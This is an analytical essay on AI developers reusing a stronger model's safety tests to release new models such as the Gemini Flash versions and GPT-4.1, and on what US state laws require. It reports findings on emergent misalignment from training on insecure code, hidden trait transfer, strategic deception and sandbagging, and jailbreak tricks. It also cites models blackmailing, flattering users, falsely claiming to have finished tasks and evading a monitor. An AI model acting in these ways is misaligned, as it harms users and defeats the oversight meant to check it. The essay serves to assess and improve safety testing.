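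Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of these models, had a model card but no Frontier Safety Framework report of its own. Google DeepMind's index of model cards lists the card, dated 19 May 2026, so claims that the model had no card are wrong.

### The argument in five cards

| Model | Date of card | Reference model | Google's reason for relying on it | Tests for severe harm on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
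| 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 3 Pro | The new model is less capable | None reported |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material gain in the areas the framework covers | Cyber only |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | The same | Cyber only |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | None | Not needed | All areas |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | No material gain in the areas the framework covers | None reported |

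Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the first version of the argument in a few lines. Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro in November and found that it reached no critical capability level (CCL). Google wrote that it could rely on those results and release 3 Flash because the new model was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". But Google also said that 3 Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship of the previous generation.

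By May 2026 Google no longer described its new Flash model as the weaker one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) acknowledges that the model "excels at agents and coding" but reports no "material increases in performance with respect to Frontier Safety" over 3.1 Pro. This is a narrower claim than the one in December, because it allows 3.5 Flash to be better than its reference model in many ways, as long as it is not materially better at dangerous capabilities. Google also ran extra cyber tests, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold in that area, and found that 3.5 Flash was below the cyber CCL.

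Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeats the argument almost word for word, again with extra cyber tests. In August, Google assessed 3.7 Flash directly in every area. It didn't explain the change, but it said that the model had "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which may be the reason. For the release of 3.8 Flash twenty days later, Google again relied on tests of another model, 3.7 Flash.

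Google kept the cards short by referring readers to earlier ones. A reader looking for the training data of 3.8 Flash has to go through the cards for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to reach the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What Google had tested on the reference models

Google had assessed each of these reference models itself and published results before relying on them. In this respect, its argument is better than OpenAI's for GPT-4.1.

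The fullest account is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For cybersecurity, Google gave the model a command line, web search and between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which took it past the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, so Google judged it below the CCL.

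The results in the other areas were further from the thresholds. In weapons tests, experts found that the model mostly saved time by summarising public information. In a study with 610 participants, it changed people's beliefs more than flashcards did, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at acting undetected or at understanding its own situation. The model cards for the later Flash models include no test of this tendency.

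Even the Gemini 3 Pro report relied partly on an earlier, similar version of the model, on which Google ran its full weapons tests and its misalignment tests. Google then used general capability tests and a few extra weapons tests to check that the final version had not changed much. Its conclusion about 3 Flash and weapons therefore depends on two comparisons, one between the early and final versions of 3 Pro and one between the final 3 Pro and 3 Flash.

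The reference for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published on 19 February, reports a full evaluation, with these results:

- **Weapons:** The model gave accurate and usable information but left out critical stages. It was below the alert threshold.
- **Cyber:** It was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro and past the alert threshold, but still below the CCL.
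- **Manipulation:** Its strongest effect on people's beliefs was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and it was below the alert threshold.
- **Machine-learning research:** It averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, where 1 is a good human solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google still placed it below the alert threshold.
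- **Misalignment:** It almost always solved three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. It did unevenly on the rest and stayed below the alert threshold.

These results fill about two pages. For details of the tests, Google referred readers to the November report on Gemini 3 Pro. In mid-2026, that was still the only framework report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

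In the February card, Google also explained why it can rely on older tests. If a model is below the alert threshold for a CCL, a "safety buffer" remains, and Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the CCL. The assumption no longer holds once a model passes the alert threshold, which is why Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash but none on weapons or manipulation.

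### Was 3.1 Pro still the stronger model?

Google said it had tested 3.1 Pro because that was its "most generally capable model" when it published each card. The scores below, a selection from the benchmark tables in the same cards, allow a partial check of premise 2, that the new model does not exceed its reference.

| Test | What it measures | Card | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
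| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Programming through a command line | May | 70.3% | 76.2% | – |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | The same | July | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work (a rating, as in chess) | May | 1314 | 1656 | – |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | May | 43.0% | 57.9% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | May | 44.4% | 40.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | May | 77.1% | 72.1% | – |
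| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | July | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | July | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Finding the right passage in a long text | July | 84.9% | 77.3% | 91.8% |

In May, 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 scores that the card gives for both. It led by 342 points in professional work, which on the Elo scale used in chess means winning about 88% of direct comparisons. 3.1 Pro was ahead on academic questions, abstract puzzles and one test of long texts. It was reasonable to call 3.1 Pro the better general reasoner, but hard to call it the more capable model overall.

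In the July comparison, 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten scores in the table. Google left out Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, the two reasoning tests on which 3.1 Pro had been ahead in May, so 3.1 Pro may still have led on those. But Google offered no evidence in the July card that 3.1 Pro was still its most capable model.

Google also changed 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-bench 2.1 from 70.3% in the May card to 73.8% in the July card without explaining why. The July score cuts 3.5 Flash's lead over 3.1 Pro from 5.9 points to 2.4.

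#### The narrower claim about dangerous areas

Google's argument allows the Flash models to be better than 3.1 Pro at some things, but requires that they made no material gain in the areas its framework covers. One of those areas is machine learning research. On MLE-Bench, 3.5 Flash scored 7 points higher than 3.1 Pro, and 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher, or one and a half times 3.1 Pro's score.

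This does not show that 3.6 Flash was near a CCL. Google tests for that with RE-Bench, not MLE-Bench. To reach the automation CCL, a model would have to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, so a model could improve a lot on MLE-Bench and still be far from that level.

The scores do count against the claim that nothing material had changed. Google uses general benchmarks, including coding and reasoning tests, to decide whether a new version needs its full tests for severe harm, and the results published in July showed large gains in coding and machine-learning engineering. Coding skill also matters for cyberattacks. Google tested for cyberattack risk again but reported no new tests on machine-learning research.

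Google may have had good evidence for its claim, but it did not publish that evidence. It wrote that "our assessments have shown" no material increase, but gave no RE-Bench score for either model. For the extra cyber tests, it reported only that each model remained below the CCL. It had published the number of challenges solved for Gemini 3 Pro, but did not do so for these models.

#### Two points in Google's favour

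Google ran most of its tests for severe harm on 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. The benchmark tables probably show the ordinary mode, since they list the model just as "Gemini 3.1 Pro". If so, the RE-Bench result of 1.27 comes from a stronger setup than the one the Flash models beat, and a Flash model could overtake ordinary 3.1 Pro without exceeding the capability Google had tested. This argument is weaker for cyber, where Google found that Deep Think added no capability.

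The safety buffer is also a better argument than the one in the Flash cards. 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold for machine-learning research, so a moderate gain over it would still leave 3.6 Flash below the CCL. Google could have admitted the gain and drawn the same conclusion. But the buffer lasts only until the next regular round of testing, and Google did not say in the cards when that was due. By July the tests of 3.1 Pro were five months old. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, Google had planned a Gemini 3.5 Pro but moved on to Gemini 4, so no newer Pro model was available to replace 3.1 Pro as the reference.

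### What the tests of 3.7 Flash showed

Google's assessment of 3.7 Flash is the best available check on its reasoning about the earlier models. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the newer model scored higher on every benchmark in its card except one on reading charts. If 3.7 Flash was below a CCL, the two earlier models almost certainly were too.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model reached no CCL, nor any of the lower tracked capability levels that Google had added to its framework in April. The model could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a research project without human help, and Google placed it below the alert threshold for machine-learning research. So the striking MLE-Bench scores had not been a sign that 3.6 Flash was close to the CCL for machine-learning research.

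The biology and chemistry results are less reassuring. Some experts got accurate, usable information out of 3.7 Flash for every step of both weapons scenarios that Google tested. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the CCL, because the average results were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details. In February, 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold. If Google had published only an argument based on tests of 3.1 Pro, as it did for 3.6 Flash 23 days earlier, readers would not have learned of the change.

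3.6 Flash may have reached the same threshold, but outsiders can't tell because Google published no weapons tests on it. Google did strengthen the model's safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse, which would reduce the harm from a wrong guess. The change between February and August may also come partly from the tests, since Google assessed 3.7 Flash under the newer framework. Such thresholds have moved before. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the weapons alert threshold in 2025, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. After Google revised its framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold.

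#### 3.8 Flash

The argument for 3.8 Flash is the weakest of the four, even though its reference model had the most recent tests. 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold in two areas, weapons and cyber. By the reasoning in the February card, Google could no longer count on the buffer in either. The company had run extra cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash for this reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) mentions no extra tests in either area and reports only that the company's assessments found no material increase over 3.7 Flash.

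The short interval makes a large jump in capabilities less likely, and Google may have run more tests than it described. But it advertised gains in software engineering, the skill most closely related to cyberattacks. Google's case would have been much stronger if it had said whether it repeated the cyber tests.

The ordinary content tests show that a model's behaviour can shift within 20 days. In languages other than English, 3.8 Flash broke Google's safety policies 5.4 percentage points more often than 3.7 Flash. Google called this a slight regression. In July it had cited an improvement of almost the same size, 5.45 points, as evidence that 3.6 Flash outperformed 3.5 Flash. As with the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google published only the changes, not the underlying rates. It also warned that results in different cards are not directly comparable, so readers can't add up the changes to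 see whether 3.8 Flash is safer than 3 Flash.

### Deep Think: a new model or a mode?

Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 without giving it its own card. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers Deep Think as a mode of that model. Google DeepMind's index has a separate entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, but none for the Gemini 3 version.

Google ran its weapons, manipulation, machine-learning and misalignment tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, and its cyber tests both with and without it. Results for the stronger setup can cover the weaker one, which is safer than using results for the weaker setup to cover the stronger one. Treating Deep Think as a mode would be risky if Google had tested only the ordinary model, because extra thinking time can evidently change an important result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, while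 Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model underneath it, had reached only the one for cyber.

In the cyber tests, the model unexpectedly did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google took running costs into account. Even with a lot of computation, it showed no higher capability. Google did not mention the February upgrade in the card, so it is unclear whether these tests covered the upgraded version.

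### Gemini 4 Argon and its critics

Gemini 4 Argon had both a model card and a long report of its own. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "our frontier model" for coding, office work and cyber defence. At first only trusted cyber defenders could use it, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Google dated the model card 13 October and that day also published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

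The longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to 217 pages. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation, and one on whether the model recognises weapons tests and deliberately does badly on them. Google also added an assessment of how far AI had automated its own research. The assessment found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated.

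In *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length, writing "This is The Way", but found it frustrating to read because Google often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. He also accused Google of spin for comparing Argon with 3.8 Flash on some measures and with 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought sycophancy was the clearest case. The Flash cards have the same problem, because the result depends on which earlier model Google picks for the comparison.

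Mowshowitz had a broader concern that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thought this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He found the decisions so far reasonable, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything". "No material increase" is an overall judgement of this kind, and Google has not published a figure for how large a gain would count as material.

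Mowshowitz had also criticised the Gemini 3 Pro documents, on which Google's case for 3 Flash depended, objecting that Google did not name its outside testers. He argued that testers whose names were public could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. The British parliamentarians had asked for the names three months before the Gemini 3 Pro report came out.

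#### When the reference model is itself near a threshold

Google can conclude less from a comparison with Argon than from one with 3.1 Pro. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google said it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and for biological information, and the tracked level for acting undetected. A model no more capable than 3.1 Pro was unlikely to reach a CCL, but a model no more capable than Argon may be close to one. The safety case then depends on the safeguards, and Google would have to show that they work as well on the new model as on Argon.

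Google's later Gemini 4 models raise this issue. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released to selected cyber defenders in late October, was better than Argon at finding security flaws and judging whether an attacker could exploit them, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google therefore could not have described Carbon as no more capable than Argon in cyber, and said instead that Carbon's protections built on Argon's. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November. Google's index of model cards had no entry for Carbon in early November, when only selected partners had access, but Google may have added one with the wider release.

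Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports Google's claim that it kept "Carbon-level protections against severe misuse". Neon replaced both Argon and 3.1 Pro, so 36 days after publishing its 217-page report, Google retired the model the report covered.

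## Whether a less capable model is a safer one

Google's argument for the Flash models and OpenAI's for GPT-4.1 both start by comparing capabilities. That comparison proves premise 2 at most. Whether premise 3 also holds depends on why the reference model got a good result.

### What lower capability rules out

A model contributes to a particular harm only if someone asks for its help, the model gives it, and the help makes a difference. The risk is roughly the product of those three probabilities, so if the third is close to zero, the risk is too, however often people ask and however readily the model answers. If testers find that a strong model cannot get a novice past the hard steps of making a pathogen, a model with less biological knowledge and weaker planning almost certainly can't either.

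This reasoning works only when a model was cleared because it couldn't give dangerous help. A developer may also clear a model that could help but refuses, or whose dangerous answers a filter catches. That finding depends on training and safeguards, which differ from one model to the next, and a model doesn't refuse more often just because it knows less.

The comparison also has to cover the relevant skill, because an overall ranking would have put GPT-4.5 below deep research and hidden its lead in one kind of persuasion.

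For biological weapons, the inference from deep research's medium rating to GPT-4.1 looks reasonable. The outside tests that followed in spring 2025 mostly addressed the second probability, how GPT-4.1 would behave.

### Outside tests of GPT-4.1

SplxAI, a security vendor, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) on 22 April, eight days after GPT-4.1 launched. The firm ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through more than 1,000 scenarios and advised businesses to be careful about switching to GPT-4.1. It first gave GPT-4.1 the system prompts (standing instructions) from its work with GPT-4o, some of them modified. A new prompt that followed OpenAI's guidance gave better results, but SplxAI's Jurinčić told CyberScoop that his team needed four to five hours to produce an effective one. CyberScoop thought less technical companies would probably reuse their old prompts and take on the new weaknesses.

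A security vendor has an interest in finding problems, and the better results from the new prompt suggest that a careful customer could fix some of them. But customers could not assume that instructions that worked for GPT-4o would protect GPT-4.1 equally well. Jurinčić also saw less reason than OpenAI did to test the safety of frontier and fine-tuned models differently, given how often OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o in its marketing.

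#### Training on insecure code

On 23 April Owain Evans, of the research group Truthful AI, presented early results on GPT-4.1 in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The full study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They asked the tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An ordinary GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones.

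Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Afterwards, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, in that it claimed AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Several controls support their reading. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had explicitly requested, for instance for teaching. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, as Evans pointed out, so a standard refusal test could have made it look fairly safe.

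GPT-4o's record was therefore a poor guide for a company that planned to fine-tune GPT-4.1. But the study also supports the idea that weaker models are safer, because the effect was nearly absent in the weaker recent models and smaller in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These comparisons don't show how GPT-4.1 would compare with o3. A system card for GPT-4.1 might not have included such a test anyway, since the effect had been public for only two months. Betley and colleagues also caution that their questions may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

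### The joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's later defence of GPT-4.1 relied on o3, and the best evidence on how the two models compare comes from a competitor, Anthropic. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, and published their results on 27 August.

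*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse requests played the user and invented the settings. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually without information about which model it was grading.

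GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with clearly harmful requests more often than Anthropic expected when the system prompt encouraged it, while o3 was more cautious. Successful requests in these tests included help with buying nuclear materials on the dark web, planning attacks on sporting events, and writing spyware. A direct request was usually enough.

Some of the harmful behavior took little skill. In one conversation, a simulated wealth manager asked GPT-4.1 to raise the fees on the savings of a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility. GPT-4.1 proposed putting 55% of her money into equities, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, and calculated that her fees would rise from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 were also especially likely to start encouraging a user's apparent delusions after advising the user to seek help.

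OpenAI (2025) found a similar gap in its own tests. On a version of StrongReject with 60 forbidden questions and about 20 jailbreak variations of each, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 and o4-mini. The two GPT models often failed on the "past tense" trick, in which the user asks how people did something harmful in the past. OpenAI found many errors in its automatic grading, but after reading a large selection of answers, it still considered the two models' weakness "extremely clear".

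Not every result favoured o3. When the models had to answer questions about real people without web access, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did better than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished an impossible task. Reasoning models as a group were neither more nor less aligned than the others. In a second Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times, choosing its own lines of attack, and o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. The evidence shows that a model's capability ranking is a poor predictor of its behaviour, but not that weaker models generally behave worse.

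### Smaller models that were as safe

Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two Claude models, was the clearest success. In the misuse tests it was about as cautious as o3 and more cautious than Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues found clearly excessive refusals in less than 1% of its conversations, against about 4% for o3, so its caution did not come from refusing everything. In OpenAI's 13 scenarios, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of misconduct overall, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than without it.

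o4-mini, a smaller model than o3, has a mixed safety record. It resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks about as strongly as o3, and in a fictional scenario that gave the models an opportunity for blackmail, it resorted to blackmail in 1% of runs, against 9% for o3. But Anthropic found it worse than o3 on misuse, and OpenAI found it weak in the misconduct scenarios. A developer would have had to test o4-mini separately to learn where it behaved like o3 and where it didn't.

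### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google had used premise 3 for severe risks before the Gemini 3 Flash models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), updated on 26 June, relied on the dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro because 2.5 Flash was "less capable". The card's separate results for ordinary content safety show that 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first three rows below show the change in how often the model broke Google's safety policies, so a positive number means more violations. The last row shows an improvement.

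| Automated test, compared with 2.0 Flash | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text requests | +4.1 points | +8.7 points |
| Requests in several languages | −0.49 points | +1.55 points |
| Requests with images | +9.6 points | +12.9 points |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 points | +33.5 points |

Comparing the two versions of 2.5 Flash is at least as informative as the comparison with 2.0 Flash. The two versions performed similarly on general benchmarks. The released version did better on hard science questions (82.8% against 78.3%) and code editing, but worse on competition maths (72.0% against 78.0%). Yet the increase in text violations more than doubled between the versions, which a comparison of their capabilities would not have predicted.

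Google attributed the result partly to its effort to make the model follow instructions and refuse fewer harmless requests. Its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Most of the real violations were responses to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for fiction. In separate assurance tests, which use questions the model's developers never see, 2.5 Flash performed about as well as 2.0 Flash. Google's explanation is plausible and the regression was probably mild, but Google gave no figures for the assurance tests or the share of false positives.

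By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reference for severe risks, produced fewer text violations than Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader who assumed that the smaller model would follow the larger one would therefore have expected an improvement, although the two comparisons use different baselines and different editions of the tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, ten days after it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

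OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One was a new training signal that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the combined changes had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said that the decision to launch was wrong.

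In the same post, OpenAI wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not promise a system card for each one.

The post also says that OpenAI ran its severe-risk tests, which check whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, "for potentially frontier models". It did internal and external red-teaming for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. If OpenAI applied this process to GPT-4.1, the label "not a frontier model" may have exempted it from the tests as well as from the report. Alternatively, OpenAI may have considered GPT-4.1 "potentially" frontier and tested it. OpenAI has not said which happened.

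### Whether safety survives further training

Developers often make a new version by training an existing model further. Research from 2026 suggests that a new version can pass the same tests as a safe one and still behave badly in situations the tests don't cover.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure-code examples with harmless chat examples, as might happen if a little bad data slipped into ordinary training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different proportions of insecure code and asked the models the same eight open-ended questions. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code, which resembles the bad training data.

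| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, with up to 90% insecure code in training | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Answers formatted as code, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Answers formatted as code, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On the ordinary questions, both models looked almost as safe as models that had seen no bad data. Further training on as many as 10,000 harmless examples did not fully solve the problem either. The misaligned models could then pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

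Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and found that harmless data often lowers the rate of misaligned answers even when it doesn't eliminate them. A developer also has far more control over its training data than these experiments assume. The results are best read as a warning that clean scores on a standard test may not prove a model is aligned.

Customers can do this kind of training too. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models from Alibaba, with 30 answers to each of the eight questions, and reports that alignment fell in all four models. The researchers fine-tuned the OpenAI models through OpenAI's API. A reference model's results can't cover this kind of training unless testers have fine-tuned that model in the same way.

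Bad traits may also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Developers commonly train small models on the output of larger ones, so a small model may inherit bad traits as well as good ones from a larger model in its family.

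### Price, reach and hidden ability

Smaller models usually cost less and reach more people. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, went to every ChatGPT user. Suppose a strong model breaks a safety rule in 0.1% of a million conversations a day, or 1,000 times. A cheaper model with half that rate and ten times the traffic would do so 5,000 times, causing more harm overall even though it is safer in any one conversation.

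A model's price could also affect the risk of severe harm. Google defines its first critical level for cyberattacks by how far a model cuts the cost of an attack, so a cheaper model with the same skill might come closer to that level. The effect is probably small, because running the model is likely to be a minor part of the cost of a serious attack.

Tests can also underestimate what the reference model can do. Suppose it solves 30% of a set of hacking challenges in the developer's tests but could solve 50% with better tools. A new model that can solve 40% is weaker than the reference model, but its ability is beyond anything the developer has measured, so the finding that a model scoring 30% is safe does not cover it.

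The joint evaluation contains an example of weak tools. Bowman and colleagues used a text-only setup built for Claude models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in calling tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a separate test, models tried to carry out a harmful task without being caught by a second model, and the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own setup, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning after each turn. A developer knows its own models better, but it faces the same difficulty when new tools or prompting methods appear after its tests.

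### Three replies from the developers' side

None of these studies found a severe risk. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned" and were not acutely concerned about sabotage or loss of control. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 gave steps for weaponising anthrax to a simulated user who claimed to be doing security research, but the study measured only whether models would help, not whether the help would work. In ordinary use, OpenAI's filters outside the model, some of which it had relaxed for the exercise, might also have blocked such an answer. The comparison with o3 remains the main public evidence on severe risk from GPT-4.1, and these tests do not contradict it.

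A developer can add that its safety framework covers only severe harm. This is a good reason not to run a full round of weapons tests in response to sycophancy or a rise in policy violations. It is a weaker reason to publish nothing, because safety reports, including those the White House commitments call for, cover more than severe harm.

The developers did run ordinary safety tests before release. Google published results for 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI published some for GPT-4.1 a month after the launch. But OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update too, without finding the problem. Developers also rerun these tests for each model, which implies that they do not expect the old results to hold. Otherwise they could reuse a stronger model's results, as they do when assessing weapons risks.

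### Which findings carry over

| Finding on the stronger model | Does it hold for a weaker one? |
|---|---|
| It could not give meaningful help with a severe harm | Usually, if the new model is weaker at the relevant skills and the tests drew out the stronger model's full ability |
| It could help, but its safeguards prevented it | No, because the safeguards may work differently on the new model |
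| It refuses everyday harmful requests and resists jailbreaks | No |
| It does not flatter or mislead users | No |
| It stays safe after customers fine-tune it | No, although weaker models were less affected by insecure code |
| It does little harm in total | Not if the new model reaches many more people |

The first row covers the risks that developers' frameworks treat as most serious, so premise 3 can justify skipping many expensive tests. The other rows mostly need cheap tests. Google split the work in roughly this way for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its eight-page card covered severe risks in one paragraph that relied on 2.5 Pro, and reported 2.5 Flash's own content-safety results, including the bad ones. OpenAI could have published a card of that length for GPT-4.1 on launch day, using o1 or deep research as the reference for weapons risks and reporting GPT-4.1's own jailbreak scores.

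## What US state laws require for new and modified models

Under the companies' own frameworks, the developer decides whether a model is a frontier model. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model by the amount of computing power used to train it. They mostly let developers decide when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

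### Which models California covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The definition does not depend on how a model ranks against others, so a model above the threshold remains a frontier model even if its developer has a stronger one or rivals overtake it.

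Developers must add the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 to train it to reason, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the finished model does, at 1.1 × 10^26.

The statute is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's output. It does not mention the compute used to train the larger model. On a plain reading, only the smaller model's own training counts, so a model trained with little compute could learn a good deal from a frontier model and still fall below the threshold.

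### The transparency report

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes releases through an API and previews for paying subscribers, but not access provided primarily to develop or evaluate the model. If SB 53 had applied to deep research in February 2025, OpenAI could not have justified waiting 23 days to publish a system card by saying that only $200-a-month subscribers had the tool.

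The required contents depend on the company's size. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, none of which concerns safety tests: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer, meaning one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with its affiliates, must also summarise:

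- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its own safety framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- anything else it did to follow the framework for that model

A system card or model card that contains this information is enough.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A model that only helps a human hacker does not meet the cyberattack part of the definition.

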